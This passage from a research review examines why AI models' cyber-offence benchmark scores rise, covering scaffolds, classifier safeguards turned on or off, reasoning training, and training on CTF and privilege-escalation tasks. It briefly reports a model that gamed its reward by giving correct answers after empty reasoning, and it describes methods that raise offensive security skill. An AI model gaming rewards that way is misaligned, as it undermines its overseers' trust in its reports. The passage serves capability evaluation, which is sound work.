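Scaffolds might matter less as models improve, because models learn to do what the scaffolds made them do. A scaffold from 2024 could raise a score by prompting the model to make a plan or check its work, and reasoning models often do both without being prompted. Scaffolds also can't raise a score that is already perfect, such as Mythos Preview's 100% on Cybench, though they might still help on harder tasks.

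Other results suggest that scaffolds matter more for newer models. Compaction did little for a model that lost track of its task early, but it lets a recent model continue for tens of millions of tokens. AISI reports that until recently many models levelled off quickly because they struggled to plan over long periods and recover from failures, so larger budgets mostly raised costs without improving results. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model could use the individual techniques but was unreliable at sequencing and adapting them over a long operation. Irregular thought that other scaffolds might be needed to find the model's upper limit.

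Both tendencies could be real. Scaffolds that supply strategy probably become less useful as models learn to plan, while those that supply memory, parallel copies or more working time become more useful. This is a guess from scattered results, because none of these studies ran several scaffolds on several generations of models at equal budgets. depthfirst's results hint that a third kind of help, telling the model how its answer will be scored, remains useful because even an excellent model cannot work that out on its own.

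If scaffolds help more when a model reasons better, the two causes interact, and studies on older models will underestimate how much scaffolds help current ones. The similar results of the four scaffolds on GPT-4.1 would then be weak evidence of how much the choice of scaffold matters for Mythos Preview.

### Safeguards on and off

Evaluators can also run a model with its safeguards on or off. Some safeguards are separate programs called classifiers, which monitor an exchange and can block it. Switching off a classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so its skill stays the same. Refusal training does alter the weights, so a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, is a slightly different model. Its score can differ from the released model's for reasons other than refusals.

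Anthropic did not let its classifiers block anything in the limited release of Mythos Preview, so that trusted defenders could use the model freely. It plans to block prohibited uses in strong models for the general public, along with many or most high-risk requests that could serve either attackers or defenders. The card does not compare cyber scores with the safeguards on and off, so it does not show how much blocking would lower a score. Refusals cannot have lowered Mythos Preview's Cybench score, which was 100%, but they could account for some of the 17% of CyberGym tasks it failed.

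A model can also stop for reasons that have little to do with skill or safety. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model run at medium effort, scored 2.5% on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues found that it often asked the user for confirmation and then ended the run because no user was there to reply. A scaffold that automatically answered "continue" might have raised its score considerably, so the low score doesn't show that reasoning training makes a model worse at security.

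Repeated attempts can help show whether a model refuses tasks at random or always refuses the same ones. The model in the earlier example can reliably solve 80% of the tasks but scores 56% because it refuses some of them. If it refuses at random, ten attempts at each task will raise its score to almost 80%, because it will nearly always accept a task at least once. If it always refuses the same tasks, its score will stay at 56%. A score could also rise with more attempts because the model can solve some tasks only some of the time, so the evaluator still has to read the records of the runs.

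Refusals can distort a trend in either direction. If developers tighten their safeguards from one model to the next, a public test will understate the growth in skill. An institute will overstate that growth if it tests older models with safeguards and newer ones without. Evaluators could prevent much of this confusion by reporting refused tasks separately from failed ones.

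## Experiments that train models on reasoning, code or tool use without security data

Researchers can measure the effect of training only by comparing versions of a model from before and after it, because running one model under several conditions measures only the effect of the conditions. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish several such versions, or checkpoints: the base model, an instruction-tuned version that has learned to follow requests, and a reasoning-trained version. If two checkpoints come from the same base model and only one had reasoning training, the difference between their CTF scores is a much better estimate of that training's effect than the difference between the scores of two commercial releases.

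Evaluators usually compare the reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model built from the same base model. The base model itself would be the ideal baseline, but the scaffold in a cyber test expects commands in a fixed format, and a model that never learned to follow instructions may fail every puzzle for that reason alone.

### Pairs tested on the same puzzles

Few published tests seem to run such a pair on the same CTF tasks in the same scaffold. The clearest figures come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment that tested a range of models on the 40 Cybench puzzles. Each model worked on a Linux machine with security tools and got one run per puzzle, with at most 30 messages and three flag submissions.

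| Instruction-tuned model | Puzzles solved | Reasoning model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 4 (10%) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 10 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1 (2.5%) | QwQ-32B | 4 (10%) |

The assessment also ran some models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0% to 5%, Qwen3-32B's from 5% to 17.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 20% to 22.5%, but these comparisons don't measure the effect of training.

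Both pairs in the table suggest that reasoning training helps, but the numbers are very small. If V3 and R1 were equally good, a gap of six or more puzzles would occur by chance about one time in seven. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, neither a reasoning model, solved one and three puzzles, so a difference of a few puzzles can easily arise without reasoning training.

The assessment's summary also contradicts its table, giving V3 a score of 25% and R1 a score of 7.5%. The table is probably right, because its scores add up to 90 solved puzzles, the total given in the discussion of the results. With the summary's figures, the total would be 89.

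The test set-up affects scores as much as the choice of model does. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports 27.5% on Cybench for DeepSeek-V3-0324, the same model that scored 10% in the risk assessment. That 17.5-point gap is larger than the 15-point gap between V3 and R1. Under the more favourable conditions, R1 might have kept its lead, or V3 might have caught up because it was less constrained. A limit on messages also favours R1 in one respect, since it can reason at length between commands without using up messages.

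The risk assessment also included four tests of security knowledge, made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. QwQ-32B solved three more puzzles than Qwen2.5-32B, but it scored only slightly higher on two of the knowledge tests (by 0.2 and 1.8 points) and lower on the other two (by 2.9 and 4.2). R1 clearly beat V3 on two tests and roughly tied on the others. The Qwen result is what we would expect if reasoning training improved a model's use of its existing knowledge, but a difference of three puzzles is weak evidence.

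*AICrypto* (2025) is a larger test in a narrower field, with 150 CTF challenges in cryptography. Cryptography is the most mathematical branch of security, so training on mathematics should help most there. All 17 models, including V3 and R1, used the same simple agent, with up to 100 actions per attempt and three attempts per challenge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 56.0%, and OpenAI's o3 reached 49.3% at its default setting and 54.0% at high effort. V3 and R1 both scored below 35%. Over the whole benchmark, which also includes multiple-choice questions and proofs, reasoning models consistently did better than general ones.

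Even so, several early reasoning models were in the bottom group with the general models, so reasoning training did not guarantee a good result. On the CTF challenges, the models did well when a known weakness applied and badly when they had to work out new mathematics. Human experts solved 81.2% of a subset of 100 challenges.

### V3 is not R1 without reasoning training

V3 and R1 were trained separately from a third model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and V3 had partly learned from R1, so V3 doesn't show what R1 was like before its reasoning training. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, reports that about 1.5 million examples were used to train the base model into V3, and that internal versions of R1 supplied the reasoning examples among them.

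R1 went through much more than a single run of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sets out the sequence:

1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model by reinforcement learning.
2. It collected worked reasoning from R1-Zero and other sources and had a model imitate it.
3. It trained that model by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.
4. It went back to the base model and had it imitate about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.
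5. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning on a wide mix of requests, including safety training.

V3's borrowed reasoning makes the gap between V3 and R1 smaller than the full effect of reasoning training. But R1's additional imitation training and its training on general requests could make the gap larger than the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone. The Cybench table also uses later updates of both models, released about two months apart, which may have brought further changes.

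Comparing R1-Zero with V3-Base would be much cleaner, because they differ only in reinforcement learning. However, it is difficult to get V3-Base to work in a scaffold at all. An evaluator could show both models a few worked examples of the command format and count the runs that failed because of the format separately.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about how reasoning training would raise CTF scores, if it does. Some think it mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find occasionally, which they call sharpening. Others think it can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

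The case for sharpening rests on pass@k, which for independent attempts with a success rate of *p* each is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with even a small chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt will almost certainly solve it at least once if the number of attempts *k* is large enough. Researchers can therefore test whether a base model catches up with its reasoning-trained version when both get the same large number of attempts.

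In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, training raises the success rate per attempt from 5% to 80% on 60 of them. On another 20, the base model succeeds on 2% of attempts, but the trained model never succeeds because it no longer tries the unusual approach that works. Neither model can solve the last 20.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 48% |
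| 10 | 28% | 60% |
| 100 | 77% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 60% |

Training seems to have created a new skill when models get one attempt at each problem, but the base model is ahead when they get 100. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of pattern across several model families, sizes and training methods. The trained models did better when the number of attempts (*k*) was small, and the base models caught up or overtook them when it was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already had all of the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that training had narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

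This is plausible because a model in reasoning training learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and those are the problems that would extend its range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this criticism of the standard method and bases a test on it. If a trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts, its range has grown. If only its pass@1 has risen, the training has just shifted probability towards solutions within the old range.

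Some trained models do seem to pass such a test. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on both sides. One method it cites, ProRL, trains for much longer, limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, and uses periodic resets. ProRL's developers report solutions that repeated sampling of the base model did not produce, with the largest gains on problems where the base model struggled. In another study the review cites, researchers gave extra reward for correct but unlikely solutions, and the trained model then proved more theorems when it had many attempts.

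Another reply is that pass@k overstates the base model's ability because it counts lucky answers. Answers to AIME problems, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Researchers have therefore proposed a stricter measure that also requires a valid chain of reasoning, and the gains from reasoning training often look larger on it. However, Tu and colleagues point out that the written chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

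The two camps may both be right about different models. *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University with artificial reasoning tasks, in which researchers controlled exactly what a model learned at each stage. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when the initial training had left room for improvement and the practice tasks were at the edge of the model's ability.

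### What the dispute means for cyberattacks

CTF tasks would be a good place to settle this dispute. A flag is a long string that nobody finds by guessing, so a success at high *k* is much better evidence of skill than a correct three-digit answer to a mathematics problem. Most tests also don't penalize wrong flags, so a user with 100 candidate flags can submit them all. With 100 answers to a mathematics problem, the user would still have to work out which one is correct. When a task lets users check every candidate this way, pass@k measures what a patient user could achieve.

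If reasoning training only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, an older model with enough attempts should solve the same puzzles as a reasoning model. The training would still matter because the model would need far fewer attempts. A solver with a 5% chance per attempt needs 20 attempts on average, while one with an 80% chance needs 1.25.

On long tasks, greater reliability is almost impossible to distinguish from new ability. A model that succeeds at each of 32 independent steps 80% of the time would need about 1,260 attempts on average to complete the whole sequence, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would need about five. An evaluator who gave each model 100 attempts would probably see the weaker one fail every time and conclude that the stronger one had gained a new ability, even though it was only more reliable at steps both could perform. Evaluators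 should therefore compare success on individual steps as well as on whole ranges before claiming that a model's abilities have grown.

Evidence that training on mathematics improves mathematics scores doesn't show that it also improves security work. In the mathematics experiments, models practised on problems similar to those in the test, so the training could directly reinforce solutions that worked. A model trained only on mathematics and code is never rewarded for capturing a flag, so any improvement in its CTF score must come from habits that carry over, such as checking a result before building on it.

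### Three ways to overstate the gain

Tu and colleagues think reasoning training works in fields where answers can be checked, but that published reports often exaggerate its effect. They name three confounds: unequal sampling budgets, more attempted answers and contamination.

A comparison has unequal budgets if the trained model gets many attempts and the base model gets one or a few. Tu and colleagues re-tested several published reasoning models under common conditions, averaging each score over 32 single attempts. One small model, Open-RS3-1.5B, had a reported score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME but scored 30.9% in the re-test. By their figures, eight of 14 reported scores were higher than the re-tested ones and six were lower. Because the AIME has so few problems, the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. The re-test is therefore better evidence that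 published scores are unstable than that they are systematically inflated.

Reasoning training can also make a model answer questions it would previously have left blank. Tu and colleagues separate this effect from better answers by looking at the questions both models attempted. They used a test of factual questions, and the number of questions differs between families.

| Family | Unanswered: instruction-tuned | Unanswered: reasoning-trained | Accuracy on shared questions |
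|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 | 103 | 12.5% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 | 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 480 | 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% |

All three reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered than the models they were paired with. In the Qwen pairs, accuracy on the questions both models answered stayed flat or fell, so overall scores could have risen only because the reasoning models answered more questions. In the DeepSeek pair, accuracy on the questions both models answered rose by 7.1 points, which answering more questions cannot explain. R1's stated confidence also matched its accuracy better than V3's did, but its accuracy on the questions it newly attempted was modest. V3 and R1 are related models, but their training differed in several ways, which weakens the comparison.

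The third problem is contamination. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of a mathematics problem and asked them to complete the text and answer it. Qwen2.5-32B answered 60.0% of problems correctly on MATH-500, an older public set, but only 3.3% on the 2025 AIME, which was too recent to have been in its training data. Much of the apparent reasoning on MATH-500 may therefore be memory, and gains measured there after reasoning training could reflect better recall rather than better reasoning.

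Unequal budgets are at least as serious a problem for CTF tasks as for mathematics, because cyber scores depend so strongly on tokens and attempts. A model's greater willingness to answer matters less for CTF tasks. On a factual quiz, a model that starts answering questions it used to decline will gain points from lucky guesses, but guessing almost never produces a correct flag. In the Cybench assessment, 83 of the 90 successes came with the first flag submitted, so the two extra submissions allowed added little.

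A model can still gain on CTF tasks through persistence, by solving puzzles it would once have abandoned after a few failed commands. This is one way reasoning training could plausibly raise a score. Unlike a lucky guess, persistence is useful to an attacker, though it would be less useful against a defended network, where each failed attempt may raise an alarm. Tu and colleagues caution that their findings, which come from mathematics, code and question answering, may not extend to agents that use tools.

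### Does training on mathematics reach security?

The popular explanation for the rise in cyber scores requires skill in mathematics to carry over to other fields. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models with various kinds of reasoning training on mathematics, science questions, agent planning, coding and ordinary instructions. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields.

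The study's controlled experiment gives more support to the popular explanation. The researchers trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitation of worked solutions. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other fields, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. The training method therefore seems to matter as well as the training content. Many open-weight "reasoning models" learned mainly by imitating a stronger model, so their weak transfer is little evidence about commercial models with extensive reinforcement learning. The study does not list security among its fields, but it does include agent planning and coding, which are closely related.

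Results on defensive work are less favourable. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests models on analysing malware and reports about attackers. Its researchers expected reasoning models such as o3 and R1 to be well ahead of the others, as they are in mathematics and coding, and were surprised to find no comparable lead. They suggest that developers may need to train models to reason about security specifically. But defenders often have to interpret a fixed set of documents, while a CTF solver can test a guess and get an answer straight away. Reasoning training rewards work that ends in a clear success or failure, so it might well help more with attackers' tasks.

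### Larger code corpora

More code in the initial training could raise cyber scores without any reinforcement learning, partly because it should help a model follow unfamiliar programs. Reasoning training may also need that code to work. Tu and colleagues cite a comparison across fields in which reinforcement learning brought broader benefits in mathematics, code and science, which models meet often in their initial training. In less familiar fields, such as logic puzzles and simulations, models made meaningful gains when they trained on those fields directly. If security resembles code, adding code data would make later reasoning training more effective, and some of the gain would come from the combination of the two. DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and programming in V3's initial training compared with V2, then built R1 on the same base, so R1's skill depends on both the initial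 training and the reasoning training.

There is little direct evidence about security. *SecPI* (2026) trained reasoning models to consider security when they write programs, and measured both their reasoning and the security of their code. After the training, QwQ-32B's reasoning included security terms on nearly 100% of the problems in two benchmarks, and models that reasoned better about security also tended to write safer code. Apparently, a model can have extensive knowledge of code and reason at length without consistently considering security. But the added training was about security, and the outcome measured was safe programming rather than attack. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how to get models to use existing knowledge than of what a larger code corpus would add.

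### Training agents to repair software

In agentic software-engineering training, a model is given a code repository and a reported bug, and it runs many commands until the program passes its tests. This training should carry over fairly well to security, because finding vulnerabilities also involves searching a large codebase and recovering from failed attempts.

The available tests of small open models found the opposite. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 323 CTF tasks from three collections to compare SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained to repair software, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size.

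| Collection | Level | SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | High school | 34.1% | 68.1% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 tasks) | University | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Professional | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| All tasks | | 12.7% | 23.2% |

Zhuo and colleagues go further than their figures allow when they conclude that debugging and code completion skills do not transfer to security. The software model solved about 41 tasks and the general model about 75, and beginners' puzzles accounted for 31 of the 34 tasks between them. On the harder collections the two models scored almost the same because both failed nearly everything. If the software model had really lost the skills for security work, it should not have fallen behind mainly on the easiest tasks.

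Trouble following instructions seems a more likely explanation. The smaller version, SWE-agent-LM-7B, solved nothing, and Zhuo and colleagues found from reading its runs that it failed to follow basic instructions, which they attribute to excessive specialisation in software repair. The 32B version did follow basic instructions, but it may have had a milder form of the same problem in an unfamiliar scaffold. After further training on CTF material, it came within two points of the general model that had received the same training, which suggests that it already had much of the skill beforehand.

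The two models are also not a true before-and-after pair, because SWE-agent-LM started from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version of Qwen specialised in programming. Separating the effects of code and agent training would require that model's score, which is missing. A score of 23% would mean that the agent training caused the drop, and 12% would mean that the specialisation in code did. The result is therefore only weak evidence that extra code and agent training together don't automatically raise CTF scores.

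CyberGym provides similar evidence, with the same gap. Wang and colleagues tested three models specialised in software repair: SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B. None reproduced more than 2.0% of the vulnerabilities, despite strong results on SWE-bench, the best-known test of software repair. An unfamiliar scaffold cannot be the reason this time, because developers had optimised all three for OpenHands, the scaffold used in these tests. But Wang and colleagues did not test the models from which the three had started, so scores this close to zero reveal little about whether agent training helped or hurt.

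Extending these results to commercial models would be a mistake. At least some of the small repair agents learned by imitating recorded runs, the method that made Qwen3-14B forget general skills in the mathematics experiment. A large company can combine reinforcement learning, many kinds of environment and several scaffolds in one training run, which should make it harder for a model to specialise too narrowly. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex passed two cyber ranges that the general GPT-5 had failed, so coding training at that scale may work quite differently. Results from the small models still show that practice at software repair can raise one kind of agent score a lot while leaving security scores near zero.

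### Training models to operate computers

Computer-use training teaches a model to operate a desktop or browser by reading the screen, choosing actions and keeping track of what it has done. It could raise scores on tasks that involve websites, administration panels or several machines. It might help less with puzzles that can be solved in a text terminal, and very little with cryptography. If computer-use training were behind the rise in cyber scores, the gains should be largest on web tasks and cyber ranges. That pattern would be easier to recognise than the ones the other rival explanations predict.

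Product releases are hard to use as evidence on this question. GPT-5.3-Codex gained 26 points on a desktop test and passed more cyber ranges than its predecessor, but OpenAI had also trained it to find vulnerabilities. The AliceAI developers came closer to an experiment. They added tool-use data to their model's earlier training, and its results on agent tests improved. However, their definition of tool use covers much more than operating a desktop, and gains on general agent tests need not extend to security, as the software-repair models show.

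## Experiments that train models on security tasks

Researchers have tested security-specific training more directly than any other rival explanation. They take an open-weight model, train it on security tasks and run the same test before and after. Almost nothing else changes between the two tests, so the difference in scores is close to the training's true effect. The gains can be very large, but they shrink quickly as the test becomes less like the training, and all the models in these experiments are small.

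### Imitating recorded solutions

In the simplest of these experiments, a model learns to imitate successful runs by other models. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* describes how researchers turned 658 CTF challenges from past competitions into working practice environments. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted each challenge six times, with at most 40 turns per attempt. For some challenges, the models received hints from human players' published solutions, and the researchers later deleted these hints from the recordings. Together the two models solved 274 challenges. The researchers kept at most two successful runs per challenge, which left 486 runs.

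They then trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on these runs, without any reinforcement learning. For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues had trained the same three models on 9,464 simulated runs, in which no command ran on a real machine. The table shows the share of 323 CTF tasks that each model solved. The tasks come from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, and all the models used EnIGMA+, an extended version of the EnIGMA scaffold.

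| Model | Before training | After 486 real runs | After 9,464 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

After training on the 486 real runs, all three models improved on all three collections, which would be very unlikely by chance. The 32-billion-parameter model solved about 32 more tasks than before. About half of these were beginners' puzzles from InterCode-CTF, where its score rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. On Cybench, it solved seven puzzles, up from two.

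The trained 32-billion-parameter model also did better than both of its teachers, which scored 30.3% and 24.5% in the same scaffold. Copying all of the teachers' runs would not produce this result, but the student was trained only on their successful runs, and on many challenges the teachers succeeded just once in 12 attempts. Leading developers have no stronger model to copy, but they could train a model on the best of its own runs.

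Some of the gain may come from practice with the scaffold, because the researchers recorded the runs in the same one they used for the tests. The success of the simulated runs fits this explanation, since a model can learn the commands and the usual order of work without feedback from a real machine. Training the same models on ordinary programming runs in EnIGMA+ would show how much of the gain depends on the security content.

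### Training and testing on the same competitions

Some of CTF-Dojo's 658 practice challenges come from the same competition series as the tests. These series are picoCTF, which InterCode-CTF uses, CSAW, which NYU CTF Bench uses, and SekaiCTF and HKCert, which are two of the four competitions Cybench draws on. CTF-Dojo removed only three challenges for also appearing in the tests.

The overlap is smaller in the runs the models learned from. Neither teacher solved any picoCTF or SekaiCTF challenges, so the students had no runs from those series to imitate. Familiarity with picoCTF from this training therefore cannot explain the half of the 32-billion-parameter model's extra solutions that came from InterCode-CTF.

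The result on NYU CTF Bench, where the 32-billion-parameter model gained about 11 tasks, is harder to interpret. The recordings include solutions to nine CSAW challenges from 2017 and 2021, years the test also covers. Even if none of the nine is in the test, organisers may reuse themes that a model could learn. The base models' earlier training data may also have included public solutions, which would affect scores both before and after this training.

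### Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles

Generating new puzzles avoids much of this difficulty. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used a program that generates 50 types of cryptography challenge and gives each challenge a random flag. They used 5,000 challenges for training and another 50, checked by hand, for testing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, allowing it to run Python code up to four times per challenge.

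The reward had four parts. A correct flag earned 1.0, code that ran without an error earned 0.5, a valid request to run code earned 0.2, and an answer in the right layout earned 0.1. An attempt with a wrong flag could still earn 0.8. The researchers trained only on easy challenges, because correct flags were so rare on the harder ones that the model learned to collect the smaller rewards instead.

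After training, the model solved 88% to 90% of the test challenges at least once in eight attempts, depending on whether it had received hints during training. It solved only 14% to 24% in at least five of the eight. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's introduction gives a starting score of 35%, while its results table gives 10%. The text also describes the final scores as results on the easy challenges, whereas the 10% covers all levels of difficulty. If that description is right, the table's gain of about 80 points is too large.

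Muzsai and colleagues attribute the gains to better tool use and more orderly problem-solving, and the training record supports them. At first the model often wrote usable code and then invented an answer without waiting for the result. The share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, and the share of answers in the right layout doubled to almost 80% within 50 steps. Correct solutions rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run, and some of that gain may reflect better cryptography skills. The researchers did not train a comparison model on non-security tasks with the same rewards for running code, so their experiment cannot separate gains in cryptography from gains in tool use and orderly problem-solving.

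The study also tested the model on 120 picoCTF tasks from six areas of security. Two of the three training versions raised the score by 11 points, to 18%, and the third raised it by one point. These results are the study's main evidence that training on cryptography helps in other areas, but the picoCTF set includes cryptography tasks and the paper reports only total scores. The agent also could not efficiently process the files that came with 95 of the tasks, so most of the gain may come from a small group of tasks that a short Python program can solve.

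On a test of 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography, the score of one version of the trained model rose from 4% to 19%, again counting a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right. Eight random guesses at a question with eight options and one correct answer would include the right one about 66% of the time. Both scores are far below that, so the model must have been failing to give usable answers. Such basic failures can greatly affect results like these, and the 15-point rise is poor evidence that the model learned any cryptography.

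### Gaining administrator rights

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran a better controlled experiment in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They tested privilege escalation, in which a model starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine and tries to gain administrator rights. A program checks whether it succeeded. Each model attempted each of 12 scenarios ten times, with up to 60 rounds per attempt. A round is one reply from the model plus the commands it requests. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below are the share of attempts that succeeded within 20 rounds.

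The researchers trained a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters in two stages. The model first imitated 2,000 successful runs by a much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that depended almost entirely on success.

| Stage | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 of 120 | 40.8% |
| After imitation | 95 of 120 | 79.2% |
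| After reinforcement learning | 112 of 120 | 93.3% |

The model trained on machines that a program generated from ten families of weakness. The researchers kept the test's passwords, file locations and similar details out of the training and searched the recordings for any they had missed. Ten of the 12 test scenarios belong to families the model had trained on, but the model had never seen those versions. The researchers deliberately left one family out of training.

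The fully trained model succeeded in every run on 11 of the scenarios. On the scenario from the withheld family, it succeeded in two of ten runs. In the failed runs, it recognised the weakness but could not fully exploit it. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, succeeded in all ten runs of that scenario. One withheld family is a small sample, but these results suggest that the training taught the model to handle particular kinds of weakness far more than it taught a general skill.

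More training also made the model's skill narrower. During reinforcement learning, its success rate stayed high on practice scenarios but began to fall on held-out generated scenarios. With an extra reward for finishing in few rounds, the held-out success rate fell from 90% to 75%. Normann and colleagues observed that agents with this reward often tried familiar attacks before they had any evidence the attacks would work. They kept an earlier checkpoint of a version trained without that reward.

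The test conditions also affected these scores. The untrained model's success rate ranged from about 22% to 42% across three prompts, while the fully trained model stayed between 88% and 92%. The measured gain depends heavily on the prompt, and training taught the model some things that a detailed prompt would have told it. Allowing more rounds can raise scores by a similar amount. DeepSeek V3.2, which received none of the training, succeeded in 52.5% of its runs within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60.

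### When security training includes mathematics

These experiments trained models on security tasks, though the model in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* also learned from other material. A team at Cisco began with a Llama model that had received extra training on 8 billion tokens of security text. They taught it to reason in writing by having it imitate about two million examples, more than a quarter of them about security. They then used reinforcement learning on security, mathematics and instruction-following together. The table compares the model before and after the reinforcement learning.

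| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM | Matching a vulnerability report to a type of weakness | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| CTIBench-ATE | Identifying attack techniques in a text | 39.4% | 49.1% |
| CTI-Reasoning | Security questions that need several steps | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| MMLU-Security | General security knowledge | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 33.1% | 43.3% |
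| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 71.0% | 83.7% |
| HotpotQA | General questions that draw on several texts | 9.6% | 54.8% |

The 5.8-point and 9.7-point gains on the first two tests could come from any of the three ingredients. Security practice is the obvious explanation, but mathematics could have improved the model's reasoning, and instruction-following could have helped it present its answers correctly. The team thinks the low starting score on HotpotQA mostly reflected poor instruction-following. Layout also affects scores on the security tests, because the scoring program reads only the last line of each response. In the same evaluation, a rival security model lost credit for many answers because it did not put them on the last line.

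Layout probably doesn't explain all of the gains, though. Scores on several multiple-choice security tests with the same rule hardly changed, so the model must already have followed it most of the time. The gains on matching reports to weaknesses seem more likely to come from practice on similar tasks. To find out, the team would have to repeat the reinforcement learning, leaving out one ingredient each time.

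The losses are also hard to explain. MMLU-Security has only 100 questions, and the final model's score varied by about 2.3 points between repeated trials, so a fall of 2.4 points may be due to chance. The model also did slightly worse on the security test designed to require several steps of reasoning, which is more surprising. In early runs, it had learned to give correct answers after empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes just the word "No", and the team had to add a penalty to stop this. Evidently, rewarding correct answers to such questions doesn't by itself make a model reason at length.

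These scores are also weak evidence of offensive skill. A model that matches a report to a type of weakness is classifying a flaw that someone else has already found and described. It has no target to explore and no chance to learn from a failed command. Knowledge may help an attacker, but the QwQ-32B results suggest that gains don't necessarily carry over between tests of knowledge and tests of attack skill.

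### From small models to the frontier

The experiments show that security training is enough to raise the scores of small models, but not that it produced the gains at the frontier. Other changes can raise the same scores, as the larger budget did for DeepSeek V3.2, and developers disclose too little to tell how much security training their models received.

Cost is unlikely to have stopped frontier developers from training models on security tasks. Normann and colleagues estimate that training their final model cost about $121 in computing time, excluding the other versions they tried. But the small models improved most on tasks close to their training, while the gains in frontier models cover many kinds of puzzle, flaws in real software and attacks on whole networks. A developer would probably need a large and varied collection of security tasks to produce such broad gains through this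 kind of training alone.

Training could have a smaller effect on larger models, because part of the improvement in small models came from repairing basic faults that frontier models rarely have, such as answering before the code has run. Large models also do well without the specific training in these studies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 privilege-escalation runs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that supplied the recordings, succeeded in 99.2%. However, their developers may have trained them on similar tasks, so these scores don't show what general ability can achieve by itself.

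Across the model sizes tested, the gains do not shrink as models get larger. Imitating the 486 real runs raised the score by 5.6 points for the models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters and by 9.9 points for the one with 32 billion. The simulated runs added 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 points, respectively. In log-odds, the gains show no clear trend with size. Frontier models are probably much larger, and three sizes from one family are a weak basis for predicting how much they would gain. The mixed results of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI trained directly on vulnerabilities, hint that returns may diminish, but OpenAI has not said how much of this training it used.

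### Would a reasoning model gain more or less?

A model that already reasons well might have less to learn from security training, because it tests its ideas and recovers from mistakes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 92% of the generated cryptography challenges at least once in eight attempts, about the same as the small Llama model after training, so training could have added little on that measure. But o3 solved only 38% of the challenges in at least five of the eight attempts, so training could still have made it more reliable.

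There is also reason to expect a larger gain. The Llama model solved hard challenges too rarely to learn from them. A stronger reasoner would succeed more often, so it could practise on harder ones. If so, reasoning training and security training would reinforce each other.

The privilege-escalation study provides some evidence for this. Before choosing their final method, the researchers varied how much of the teacher's written reasoning they kept in the recordings and whether the teacher had seen the solution. Each version of the student learned from 2,000 recordings, then made 500 attempts at generated scenarios it had not practised.

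| Reasoning kept in the recordings | Teacher had seen the solution | Teacher had not seen it |
|---|---|---|
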